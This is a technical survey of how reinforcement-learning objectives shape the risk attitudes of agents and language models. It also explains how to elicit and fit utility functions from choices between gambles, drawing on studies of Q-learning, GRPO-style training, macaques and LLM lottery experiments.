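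Rabin's theorem, under which refusing small bets at every level of wealth implies refusing extremely favourable large ones, also does not apply to this agent. With κ = 0.5, it accepts a 50–50 bet of any size whenever the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss. It refuses a bet to win $105 or lose $100 but accepts one to win $6,100 or lose $2,000.

Choosing f(e) = 1 − exp(−be) does produce expected utility, because the balance condition becomes m = −(1/b) ln E[exp(−bX)], the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent with coefficient b. Beggs notes that for other curved functions, applying f to the error generally gives a different certainty equivalent from using f as a utility function. To get expected utility with a different u, the designer can apply u to the payoff before computing the error. Q then settles at E[u(X)].

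An agent's behaviour can show whether it transforms the payoff or the error. Shen and colleagues fitted both versions to the choices of 30 people who each played 80 rounds of a three-step investment game. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and gives better models lower scores. Transforming the error lowered the score by 500 points relative to ordinary Q-learning, while transforming the payoff lowered it by only 23. Part of that gap may reflect how quickly people reacted to losses while still learning, rather than their settled preferences.

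### When the uncertainty resolves over several steps

In a multi-step task, the prediction error also includes the estimated value of the next situation, so f applies to chance in the transitions as well as in the payoffs. The agent's valuation therefore depends on when the random events occur. Suppose a first coin toss either pays 4 or leads to a second toss, which pays 1 or 4. The agent values the second toss at 1.75, so at the start it faces an even chance of 4 or 1.75, which it values at 2.31. It would value a single draw with the same final probabilities, a 25% chance of 1 and a 75% chance of 4, at 2.5.

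This violates the condition, stated with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that only the final probabilities matter. Beggs proves that such agents converge to recursive preferences, which are used in macroeconomics to describe a person who values the present by combining today's payoff with a certainty equivalent of the future. He also shows that when the payoff itself is random, these preferences are generally inconsistent over time, so the agent may abandon a plan it first preferred. A designer of choice tests therefore has to keep the number of stages the same across gambles or vary it deliberately.

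### Exponential utility as an explicit objective

Some algorithms build exponential utility into the objective directly and apply it to the return, the total reward over a whole episode. Maddison, Lawson and colleagues (2017), in *Particle Value Functions*, write the objective as

(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)].

This is a certainty equivalent. A negative β gives a CARA agent with b = −β, and a positive β gives a risk-seeking one. The certainty equivalent approaches the best possible return as β goes to infinity and the worst as β goes to minus infinity. The engineer's gamble is worth 1.64 at β = −1, 2.5 in the limit β = 0 and 3.36 at β = 1.

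Exponential utility is convenient for multi-step tasks because the agent can ignore the reward it has already collected: adding a constant to every outcome never changes its choices. With a logarithmic utility of total return, an agent that had already collected 100 would take more risk in the next gamble than one that had collected 1, so its policy would have to depend on past reward.

The exact objective is hard to estimate from samples, so Maddison and colleagues approximate it using K simulated trajectories run together. In a one-step task, the approximation is the expected value of (1/β) times the log of the mean of exp(β × payoff) over the K samples. With K = 1, this is the average payoff. With β = 1, the gamble is worth 2.5 at K = 1, 2.93 at K = 2 and close to 3.36 when K is large, so the number of samples affects the agent's risk attitude. At K = 2 the objective also violates independence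 slightly. The gamble and a sure 2.93 have equal value, but mixing each half-and-half with a sure 4 gives 3.57 for the gamble and 3.53 for the sure 2.93.

A designer may choose a risk-seeking objective only to help the agent explore. Maddison and colleagues trained agents on Cliffworld, a small grid-navigation task with a rarely found reward. No run with β = 0 solved it, even with 64 trajectories at a time, while agents trained with a high enough β did. Even if their designer cared only about the average return, the trained policy would still have the preference for risk that β introduced.

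### Control as inference

Another line of work, control as inference, reaches the same formula by defining a success signal that appears with probability proportional to exp(return), then finding the policy that makes the signal most likely. Up to a constant, the log of the signal's probability is log E[exp(return)], the exponential-utility objective with β = 1. An agent that maximised this objective would value the gamble at 3.36 and choose it over a sure 3.

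This optimism comes from conditioning on the signal. If the agent takes the gamble and the signal appears, the probability that the payoff was 4 is e⁴/(e + e⁴), or about 95%. The calculation therefore favours the gamble as if the agent could control which payoff it receives.

Many algorithms instead maximise a lower bound on this objective. Let P be the distribution of trajectories under some reference policy, and Q any other distribution. Then

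log E_P[exp(return)] ≥ E_Q[return] − KL(Q, P),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P. If Q can change everything, including the environment's luck, the best Q reaches equality and the objective is risk-seeking. If Q can change only the agent's actions, the right-hand side becomes the average return minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The gamble then counts as 2.5 before the penalty, so the objective is risk-neutral in reward. (The penalty leaves a mark of its own on the policy, and the training record helps to undo it.) An engineer who hears that an agent was trained by control as inference can't tell its risk attitude without knowing which version the code uses.

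### Pessimistic critics

Actor-critic algorithms train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the value of those actions. TD3 and SAC, two popular actor-critic algorithms for robot-like control tasks, train two critics and compute their learning targets from the lower of the two estimates. Nauman and Cygan (2024), in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, interpret this pessimism as expected-utility maximisation with an exponential utility, so that the policy maximises a certainty equivalent of the value.

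Taking the lower of two estimates only loosely matches the behaviour of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). The lower estimate equals the mean of the two minus their standard deviation, whereas a CARA agent's exponential utility subtracts an amount roughly proportional to the variance, so no single coefficient b reproduces the minimum for both small and large disagreements.

Each critic estimates an average return, so the two disagree because of limited data and imperfect fitting, even if every payoff is certain. After enough tries of the engineer's gamble, both critics should settle near 2.5, the penalty should disappear, and the agent should take the gamble. Such an agent avoids options it knows little about, which an engineer could easily mistake for an aversion to the spread of payoffs.

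### Language models with right-or-wrong rewards

Companies train language models to solve mathematics and programming problems by sampling several answers to each prompt and giving each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the main algorithms for this training each perform gradient ascent on an increasing function of p, the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly.

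Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let ∇ denote the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. Each algorithm assigns a weight to every sampled answer and moves the parameters by the average of weight × ∇ log π(y). Since ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), and the model samples y with probability π(y), the two factors of π(y) cancel in the average.

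REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0. Its expected update is the sum of ∇π(y) over all correct answers. This sum equals ∇p, where p is the probability of a correct answer, so the algorithm performs gradient ascent on p itself.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages over the correct ones. This divides the update by the fraction of answers that were correct, which gives ∇p/p, the gradient of log p.

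GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average doesn't change the direction of the expected update. A reward that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p).

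The factor in front of ∇p shows how much each objective emphasises a prompt.

| Algorithm | Objective for one prompt | Factor at p = 0.02 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 50 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin(√p) | 7.1 | 2 | 10.1 |

The last two rows are for very large groups. With M samples per prompt, rejection sampling multiplies ∇p by (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p. For 16 samples and p = 0.02, this factor is 13.8 instead of 50, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. GRPO implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that a larger constant brings the objective closer to p.

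Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, make log p the explicit target. They start from the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that k independent attempts all fail. REINFORCE keeps only the first term. Averaging over the correct answers in a group of N climbs the first N terms. Under REINFORCE, extra samples only make the update less noisy, but under this method they also change what the model is trained to maximise. In code, it differs from GRPO by one line, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. (The practical version, which also subtracts the mean, climbs N − 1 terms.)

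*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) puts REINFORCE and maximum likelihood into a single family of objectives, (p^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), where p is the probability of success. Setting γ = 0 gives REINFORCE, the limit γ → 1 gives the maximum-likelihood objective log p, and larger values emphasise hard prompts even more. This is the formula for CRRA utility with p in place of the payoff, so γ resembles a coefficient of risk aversion.

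### Why these are not utilities over payoffs

Training a model on log p, where p is its probability of success, gives no reason to expect it to be cautious with money. A right-or-wrong task has only two payoffs, so the expected utility of answering is u(0) + p(u(1) − u(0)). This is a straight line in p for every utility function u, so every increasing u ranks success probabilities identically. A utility function is applied to each payoff before averaging over outcomes, whereas the logarithm and the arcsine are applied to p after the averaging.

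The transform doesn't affect which policy is best on a single prompt, because any increasing function of p is highest where p is highest. Davis and Recht add that a sufficiently flexible model would reach p = 1 on every prompt under any of these objectives. The choice of transform matters when limited capacity or training time forces a trade-off between prompts. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, and training could produce either of two pairs of success rates on them.

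| Objective, averaged over both prompts | Rates 0.60 and 0.42 | Rates 0.99 and 0.02 | Preferred pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (REINFORCE) | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.60 and 0.42 |
| log p (rejection sampling, maximum likelihood) | −0.69 | −1.96 | 0.60 and 0.42 |
| arcsin(√p) (GRPO) | 0.796 | 0.806 | 0.99 and 0.02 |

The first pair scores slightly higher under REINFORCE because its average is higher. It scores much higher under the logarithm, which heavily penalises a success rate of 0.02. The second pair scores higher under GRPO, although that model gets fewer answers right. The function arcsin(√p) is concave below one half and convex above it, so progress from 0.60 to 0.99 gets more weight than it does in the average.

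This trade-off formally resembles a choice between gambles, with the prompt as the chance event and the success rate as the payoff. But training makes the trade-off, and the model never faces that choice. The trade-off shows up only in how ability is spread over prompts, so an engineer has to compare success rates on many prompts to detect it. The model's answers to questions about gambles would reveal nothing about it.

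Experiments give some support for such an effect. Tajwar and colleagues report that GRPO and RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that subtracts the average reward of the other samples, drove success rates on individual prompts towards 0 and 1, while their maximum likelihood method kept the rates broadly spread. When they trained two Qwen3 language models on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, their method also produced at least one correct answer on a larger share of the training prompts than GRPO did.

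The REINFORCE objective does not favour extreme success rates, so RLOO's result must come from the course of training. Suppose training could adjust the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), separately for each prompt. The gradient with respect to the log-odds would then be p(1 − p) times the factor in the earlier table. At p = 0.02, that is about 0.02 under REINFORCE, 0.14 under GRPO and 0.98 under log p. REINFORCE barely changes the success rate on hard prompts, so they may still be hard when training stops. A spread-out or polarised pattern of success rates can therefore reflect the speed of learning as well as the objective's optimum.

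Researchers disagree about whether one transform is better than the others. Tajwar and colleagues regard maximum likelihood as the principled choice and ordinary REINFORCE as a first-order approximation to it. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform over p itself. They note that log p is a true likelihood only when a prompt has a single correct answer, and they expect the best choice to vary by task. Zheng's analysis supports that expectation, because the best γ in it depends on the evaluation metric, how easily each prompt's success rate changes, and sampling noise. Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, adopted the maximum-likelihood scaling for a system that writes and solves its own programming problems, but noticed no large or consistent difference from GRPO's scaling in early runs, which weren't a controlled comparison.

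The choice of prompts can also alter the transform. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) derives another increasing function of p for a method that skips prompts on which a few trial answers are all correct or all incorrect. The preprint carries a notice of an unresolved issue, and its results may change. An engineer who wants to know the objective needs to know how prompts are selected as well as which algorithm is used.

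### Graded rewards for language models

When rewards can take many values, these algorithms can affect a model's attitude towards payoffs. Suppose a model can give two answers to a prompt, one that always earns 2 and one that earns 1 or 4 with equal probability. REINFORCE maximises the average reward, so it trains the model to give the second answer, which averages 2.5. GRPO does the same with very large groups, because the standard deviation of rewards is then almost the same in every group and affects only the speed of learning.

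With groups of two, however, GRPO turns any two different rewards into +1 and −1, whatever the gap between them, because it subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Training therefore depends only on how often an answer wins. The gamble beats the sure 2 half the time, so neither answer gains probability on average. If the chance of a 4 falls to 45%, the model learns to give the sure answer, although the gamble still earns 2.35 on average. Groups are usually larger than two (Tajwar and colleagues used 16 in their Qwen3 runs), but the example shows that a model trained on payoffs with GRPO need not be risk-neutral in them.

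*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the logarithmic objective to graded rewards. Average reward equals the probability of exceeding a threshold, summed over all thresholds in the reward's range. The paper's objective sums the logarithm of that probability instead. This puts heavy weight on rare high rewards, because the logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero.

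Applied to payoffs between 0 and 4, this objective strongly favours risk. A policy that always takes a sure 2 has no chance of exceeding 3, so its score is minus infinity. A gamble with a 10% chance of 4 and a 90% chance of 1 scores higher, although it averages only 1.3. The best policy takes the sure 2 about 26% of the time and the gamble otherwise. An expected-utility maximiser never gains by randomising, because a mixture of two options can't have a higher expected utility than both of them.

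The objective again depends on the number of samples. With N samples per group, training maximises the sum of the first N terms of a series whose kth term is the expected highest of k rewards, divided by k. With one sample, this sum is the average reward, and the sure 2 scores much higher than the 10% gamble. The sure 2 still scores higher with 15 samples, but the gamble scores higher with 16. An engineer could therefore reverse the model's preference between these two policies by increasing the group size, without changing the reward or the payoffs.

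Ramasubramanian and colleagues observed a related contrast when they trained models to make programs run faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the original program, while those trained with the new objective reached a 7.7-fold speed-up, counting only the best of 1,024 attempts. That measure favours an objective designed to preserve rare successes. It doesn't show how good a single attempt would be, which is what matters to someone who can run the model only once.

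## Designing choices between gambles and fitting a utility to them

The training objective predicts how a fully trained agent will choose, but a detail as small as the number of samples per group can change the prediction. To test it, the engineer has to offer the agent gambles, find the sure payoff it values as much as each gamble, and fit a utility function to the results. Economists developed this procedure for people, and most of it works for trained agents too. The amount of data differs, though, because some agents can answer only one question per training run, while others reveal how strongly they lean towards each option.

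### Fixing the payoff and getting enough choices

The engineer first has to decide whether the utility function u applies to the points from a single choice or to the agent's running total, because the two lead to different fits. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a sure 38 points and an even chance of 100 or nothing. If it has CRRA utility over the points from this choice alone, its coefficient is 0.284. If it has CRRA utility over a total that already includes 1,000 points, its coefficient is about 10.4. Anything else that could affect the agent's choices, such as delay, the number of chance stages or the order of the options, should stay constant or vary independently of the payoffs.

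The simple learners described earlier provide only one comparison per training run, so the engineer must train a fresh copy on each pair. Every copy needs the same rule, the same parameters and the same conversion of payoffs into rewards, since a change to any of these can change u.

Bisection keeps the number of training runs down. The certainty equivalent of the gamble lies between 1 and 4, so the engineer starts with a sure 2.5 and then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining interval. For the fractional adjustment agent with a = 0.5, the sure payoffs would be 2.5, 1.75, 2.13, 1.94, 1.84 and 1.80. These six comparisons place the certainty equivalent between 1.80 and 1.84 (the true value is 1.83). Each comparison needs several runs, because luck can fix an agent on the wrong option, and the last few comparisons are close to indifference, where learning has to be slowest. One early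 mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the interval, so it's worth repeating the comparisons at both ends of the final interval.

Testing an agent takes much less computation if the agent takes gambles as input, because it can then make thousands of choices after one training run. Such an agent can be a network that receives payoffs and probabilities as numbers, or a language model that reads the gambles as text.

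### Described and experienced gambles

Those easily obtained answers may not describe the utility function that training produced. Oyarzun and Sarin's results don't cover choices between known payoff distributions. Telling a Cross agent the odds gives it no payoff to update on, so its learning rule can't be used to predict its choice.

People also treat the two situations differently. They tend to choose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds, and too little when they learn by sampling. The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Ido Erev call this the description–experience gap. Sampling alone can explain part of it, because an agent that tries a gamble ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing a payoff that comes up one time in ten.

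A language model's choices may also differ between the two forms because training with graded rewards changes how often it gives the responses that earned them, whereas its answers to written questions about gambles may depend more on the text it learned from and on other tuning. A model trained by GRPO in groups of two could learn to favour a steady response over a slightly better but riskier one, and still choose the gamble in a written question. The engineer should therefore offer some gambles in both forms, with the same payoffs and probabilities, before using described gambles to draw conclusions about trained behaviour.

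### Tracing the curve

Each certainty equivalent gives one point on u. The fractile method finds more points by using each certainty equivalent as a payoff in the next gamble. Bujold, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues used this method on two macaques in *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys* (2021), with blackcurrant juice as the payoff. They set the utility of no juice at 0 and the utility of 0.5 ml at 1. Under expected utility, a gamble with an even chance of each has a utility of 0.5, so the sure amount that a monkey chose half the time against this gamble also has a utility of 0.5.

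To find that amount, they offered sure rewards in steps of 0.05 ml and fitted a logistic curve to how often the monkeys chose the sure reward. Two new even-chance gambles, one between nothing and the midpoint and one between the midpoint and 0.5 ml, gave the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. A final round gave the amounts with utilities of 0.125 and 0.875. Each option appeared on both sides of the screen to control for side preference. The monkeys had learned over two years what the bars on the screen meant, so these gambles were partly described and partly experienced.

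For the fractional adjustment agent with a = 0.5, the method gives utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 at payoffs of 1, 1.36, 1.83, 2.54 and 4. Each quarter of the utility range spans a wider range of payoffs than the one before, as it must when u is concave. The method's weakness is that errors accumulate. If the engineer puts the midpoint 0.1 too high, every later gamble contains the mistake.

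### Checking for probability weighting

The fractile method also assumes that the agent gives a 50% chance a weight of one half. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, replaces each probability p with a weight w(p). The value of a two-outcome gamble is then w(p) times the utility of the higher payoff plus 1 − w(p) times the utility of the lower one. An agent with a linear utility function can look risk-averse if it underweights the chance of the higher payoff.

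Three agents all value an even chance of 1 or 4 at 1.83. One of them, the weighting agent, has a linear utility function u and gives the higher payoff a weight of 0.28 instead of its probability of 0.5.

| Even-chance gamble | CARA, b = 0.69 | CRRA, coefficient 1.37 | Linear u with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 4 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 1 or 1.83 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| 1.83 or 4 | 2.54 | 2.63 | 2.43 |
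| The answers from the two rows above | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.56 |

The last row tests whether the agent treats an even chance as one half. If it does, an even chance of the quarter point and the three-quarter point has a utility of 0.5, so its certainty equivalent must be the midpoint again, whatever the shape of u. The weighting agent's certainty equivalent is 1.56 instead, so a curved u can't be the whole explanation.

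Once u is known, the rest of the weighting function w can be measured by varying p in gambles that pay 4 with probability p and 1 otherwise. With u(1) = 0 and u(4) = 1, the utility of each gamble's certainty equivalent is w(p). For an agent without probability weighting, plotting w(p) against p gives a straight line from 0 to 1.

Risk-sensitive Q-learning can also produce a curved w. With κ = 0.5, the Q-learning agent values every two-outcome gamble exactly as an agent with linear utility and the weighting function w(p) = p/(3 − 2p) would. Gambles with three outcomes can distinguish the two agents. If a gamble pays 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, the Q-learning agent values it at 1.80. The weighting agent values it at 1.69 if it follows cumulative prospect theory, which applies w to the probability of getting each payoff or more.

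Bujold and colleagues found that a model with both a curved utility and probability weighting fitted their monkeys' risky choices better than one with a curved utility alone. The monkeys' apparent taste for risk came partly from overweighting an even chance of the larger reward. The experiment used only even chances, so it measured the weighting function only at a probability of one half.

### Why the stakes have to vary

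In the table above, the CARA and CRRA agents never differ by more than 0.09. An engineer who tests only payoffs between 1 and 4 would need very precise answers to tell them apart. Larger stakes make the difference obvious. The next table adds a risk-sensitive Q-learning agent with κ = 0.24. All three agents agree on the value of an even chance of 100 or nothing. The CRRA agent has no other wealth.

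| Agent | 0 or 100 | 0 or 1,000 | 1,000 or 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, b = 0.01 | 38 | 69 | 1,038 |
| CRRA, coefficient 0.284 | 38 | 380 | 1,049.7 |
| Risk-sensitive Q-learning, κ = 0.24 | 38 | 380 | 1,038 |

An engineer who fitted CARA to the small gamble would expect the agent to accept a sure 70 in place of the large one. If the agent's utility is CRRA, the agent will turn down any sure amount under 380. Multiplying the stakes by ten distinguishes the CARA agent from the other two, but the CRRA and Q-learning agents still make the same choices. The engineer has to add a constant to both payoffs to tell those two apart. A good design therefore includes some gambles that differ only in scale and some that differ only by a shift.

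Varying the stakes can also show that no simple family of utility functions fits the choices. The monkeys were risk-seeking for small amounts of juice and risk-averse for larger ones, a pattern that neither CARA nor CRRA can produce.

### Testing the axioms

A fitting program will return a utility function even for an agent that has none, so the engineer needs to test the axioms separately. A dominance test checks, for example, whether the agent prefers an even chance of 2 or 4 to an even chance of 1 or 4. To test transitivity, the engineer offers all three pairs from a set of three options and looks for a cycle in the choices. To test independence, the engineer mixes both options in a pair with the same third payoff and checks whether the preference reverses. The risk-sensitive Q-learning agent failed this last test.

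Randomness in choice complicates the independence test. Mixing each option half-and-half with a sure 4 halves the difference in their expected utilities, so even an agent that satisfies the axiom chooses less consistently. Under the logistic model described below, an agent that takes the sure 2 in 83% of trials would take the mixture containing it in only 69%. This drop doesn't violate the axiom, but a change in which option the agent chooses more than half the time would suggest a violation.

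### Choice noise

Most trained agents choose partly at random. The usual model gives the probability of taking the sure option as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−λ × gap)),

where the gap is the utility of the sure option minus the expected utility of the gamble, and λ is the sensitivity to it. If we multiply u by 10 and divide λ by 10, every choice probability stays the same. The data therefore determine only the product of the two, and an agent that chooses very consistently may have strong preferences or little noise.

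Language models have the same ambiguity. Their software divides the model's scores for the possible next words, called logits, by a temperature setting before turning them into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that sampled choices can't separate the scale of utility from the temperature unless the temperature is known. The risk attitude can still be inferred, because it depends on ratios of utility differences.

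The logistic model has a worse problem. With u(x) = −exp(−bx) and λ = 50, increasing b makes the agent take the sure 2 more often only up to a certain value of b, although we might expect it to do so for all b.

| b | Chance of taking the sure 2, noise on expected utility | Chance of taking the sure 2, noise on certainty equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
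| 10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

In the middle column, the most risk-averse agent chooses almost at random. Raising b shrinks exp(−bx) at every payoff, and at b = 10 both options have utilities within 0.00003 of zero, so the noise is much larger than the difference between them. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that standard random utility models of risk can produce this pattern, and warn that the models may give biased estimates or leave the risk attitude unidentified. Here, an agent that takes the sure 2 in 83% of trials could have a b of either 0.69 or 2.6.

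Offering other sure payoffs resolves this ambiguity. When the sure payoff is 1.5, the agent with b = 0.69 takes it about 3% of the time, and the agent with b = 2.6 takes it about 70% of the time. An engineer who looks for the payoff at which choices split evenly should also check that the split changes on either side of it. For the agent with b = 10, choices split almost evenly against every sure payoff from 1 to 4, so an even split alone doesn't show indifference.

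Another remedy is to change where the noise enters. The last column of the table applies the logistic function to the difference in certainty equivalents, with a sensitivity of 5 per point, and the chance of taking the sure 2 then rises with b throughout. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend random parameter models, in which the agent draws a new b on each trial and chooses accordingly. Since the agent prefers the sure 2 whenever b exceeds about 0.48, shifting the distribution of b upwards can only make that choice more common. These models never predict a dominated choice, though, so a fit to real data must also allow for errors. Buchanan and Foster use a utility that is linear in their risk parameter, so the gap changes steadily in one direction as the parameter rises.

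The right noise model depends on where the agent's randomness comes from. For a language model that answers with a single letter, Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling from the logits is equivalent to adding random noise from a particular distribution to each logit and picking the highest. The logistic function is therefore exact for differences in logits, but we still have to assume that these are proportional to differences in expected utility. By contrast, an agent programmed to explore by choosing at random in 10% of trials takes the worse of two options 5% of the time, however bad that option is. In a logistic fit, those errors would look like weak preferences.

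The engineer learns most about b from choices near indifference. In a logistic model, the information from one choice is proportional to P(1 − P), which is about five times as high at 50% as at 95%. Buchanan and Foster therefore advise a broad first round of gambles, then a second round concentrated near the estimated indifference points. Irrelevant features also sway these choices most easily, so every pair should appear in both orders.

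### Response times

The logistic model assumes a shape for the noise. Without an assumption like this, even a clear majority of choices for one option doesn't show that it has the higher average utility, because rare but very large disturbances could favour the other one. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer (*Time Will Tell*, 2021) showed that response times can replace the assumption if people decide faster when the momentary difference in utility is larger.

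Suppose a person chooses A at least as often as B within every time limit. Fast choices correspond to large momentary differences in utility, so differences above any given size favour A at least as often as B. Averaging over all sizes shows that A's mean utility is at least as high as B's.

Response time can't be used directly to measure strength of preference in most trained agents. A neural network that answers in a single pass performs the same amount of computation whether the options are nearly equal or far apart, so its response time doesn't indicate its preference. For a language model with accessible logits, the score difference is a better measure of strength. A model that writes out its reasoning takes varying amounts of time, but the engineer would first have to show that it writes less when the choice is easy, for example on pairs where one option dominates.

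For simple learners, the number of training rounds is a closer parallel. Under a Cross rule with a small step size θ, the drift takes about 4.6/(θ × gap) rounds to raise the preferred action's probability from 50% to 99%, where the gap is the difference in expected utility. If the engineer holds θ fixed and averages over runs, a pair of options that takes twice as long to settle has half the utility gap.

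### Diminishing value or dislike of risk

Even a reliable concave u faces the old objection that it can't distinguish diminishing value from a dislike of gambling. Reading the curve as diminishing value goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, while Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended the view that u only represents choices. Both camps usually assumed that expected utility theory can't separate value from risk attitude.

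In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue that it does. They imagine a second good, y, alongside money, m. When nothing is uncertain, the agent ranks combinations of the two by f(m) + y, so f gives the value of money in units of y. They also require that the amount of y an agent holds never affects its preferences between gambles over money.

If the agent satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, its utility must then have the form g(f(m) + y) for some increasing function g. An extra unit of y shifts the input of g by a constant, and this shift must leave every preference between money gambles unchanged. Only linear and CARA functions have this property. The utility of money is therefore g(f(m)), where f carries the diminishing value and g has a single coefficient α for the attitude to pure risk. The Arrow-Pratt coefficient of u splits accordingly:

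coefficient of u = α × f'(m) + coefficient of f.

The utility u(x) = −1/x has coefficient 2/x. It could come from f(x) = ln x with α = 1, where each part contributes 1/x, or from f(x) = −1/x with α = 0, where diminishing value accounts for the whole coefficient. Choices between gambles over x alone fit both equally well. The yardstick is a thought experiment, but Alaoui and Penta also discuss using a real good that comes close to it.

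Both cases are easy to build with reinforcement learning. Suppose the engineer retrains two of the earlier agents with a second payoff y added to the reward. The fractional adjustment agent with a = 0.5 gets a reward of x + y, and the Cross agent gets 1 − 0.5^x + y, with y small enough to keep its reward between 0 and 1. With y held constant, both agents choose between gambles over x as if their utility were u(x) = −exp(−0.69x). But the fractional adjustment agent treats every extra point as worth one unit of y, while for the Cross agent, going from 1 point to 2 is worth 0.25 units and going from 2 to 3 is worth 0.125. On Alaoui and Penta's definition, the fractional adjustment agent dislikes pure risk. The Cross agent is neutral towards it but values each extra point less than the one before.

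The engineer had to add y to the reward to get this answer. The original agents never encountered a second good and have no preferences about it, so their behaviour gives no basis for separating value from risk attitude.

Bujold and colleagues tried to measure value without risk or a second good. They offered the monkeys two sure amounts of juice that differed by 0.02 to 0.06 ml, and recorded how often the animals picked the larger one. If the noise in their choices is constant, the monkeys pick the larger amount more reliably where the utility function is steeper, so adding up the slopes gives the whole curve. This riskless utility was close to linear, whereas the utility fitted to risky choices was strongly curved, even after allowing for probability weighting. Only the riskless curve predicted choices between sure amounts.

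That result counts against using one u for both kinds of choice, but it doesn't fit Alaoui and Penta's scheme neatly. With a linear f, u would have to be CARA, but the monkeys' risky utility was S-shaped. The riskless measurement also depends on the noise being constant. If the monkeys found large amounts harder to tell apart, the method would show a flattening curve even if they valued each drop of juice equally.

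### Fitting utilities to language models' lottery choices

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested six open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on written lotteries. They generated two sets of 10,000 questions. Each question offered a choice between two lotteries, each with two possible prizes. The two lotteries had the same average prize in one set, but could differ in the other. The average prize of a lottery lay between $100 and $1,000, and the chance of the larger prize between 20% and 80%. They fitted several families of utility function, all with logistic noise, and measured how often each fit predicted a model's choices on held-out questions.

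In the set with different averages, the accuracy of the best fits ranged from 60% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, to 94% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The version of that Llama model without instruction tuning reached only 70%. Wang and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models behave more like utility maximisers, and warn against interpreting a fitted utility before checking that it predicts the model's choices. They also simulated noisy choices from known utility functions. With logarithmic utility, the true function predicted only 94% of the simulated choices because of the noise, so the score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may be close to the best possible.

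The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models depends mostly on the Llama pair. On lotteries with different averages, the two Qwen2.5-7B models have identical accuracies, to the last digit, for every family except CRRA, which suggests a copying error. Some fits also seem to have failed. CARA predicted only 20% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices between lotteries with equal averages, so reversing every prediction would have given 80%.

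The choice of noise model may explain the most striking result, which is that CRRA predicted 56% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices while the Epstein-Zin family predicted 94%. Economists use Epstein-Zin preferences to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to delay. With a single lottery and no delay, the formula reduces to an increasing function of the CRRA certainty equivalent, apart from tiny constants added for numerical stability. The two families therefore rank lotteries identically when their risk coefficients match.

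The Epstein-Zin and CRRA fits apply noise on different scales. The fitted Epstein-Zin coefficient was 3.5. Under CRRA with that coefficient and prizes in the hundreds of dollars, expected utilities usually differ by less than 0.0001, so the logistic model predicts choice probabilities near 50% unless its sensitivity is extremely high. Apesteguia and Ballester describe this problem. CRRA utility may well fit the agent's choices, and the noise term may have made the right coefficient impossible to find.

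### Stable rankings and unstable risk attitudes

Buchanan and Foster avoided that problem and tested consistency more thoroughly. They asked twelve language models to choose between investments, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and to answer with a single letter. Expected returns ran from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. For seven open models, they read the models' scores for the letters A and B directly. For five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they asked each estimation question 20 times. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged out the effect of position.

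The fitted utility was μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in per cent and R is the average squared return, which equals the variance plus μ². This is the expected value of the quadratic utility x − βx², where x is the return in per cent. A positive β means risk aversion, and all twelve estimates were positive, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B).

These differences affect choices. Suppose one investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. A model prefers the riskier one if its β is below 0.0057. By these estimates, Claude 4.6 Sonnet (β = 0.005) should lean towards the riskier investment and GPT-4o (β = 0.007) towards the safer one.

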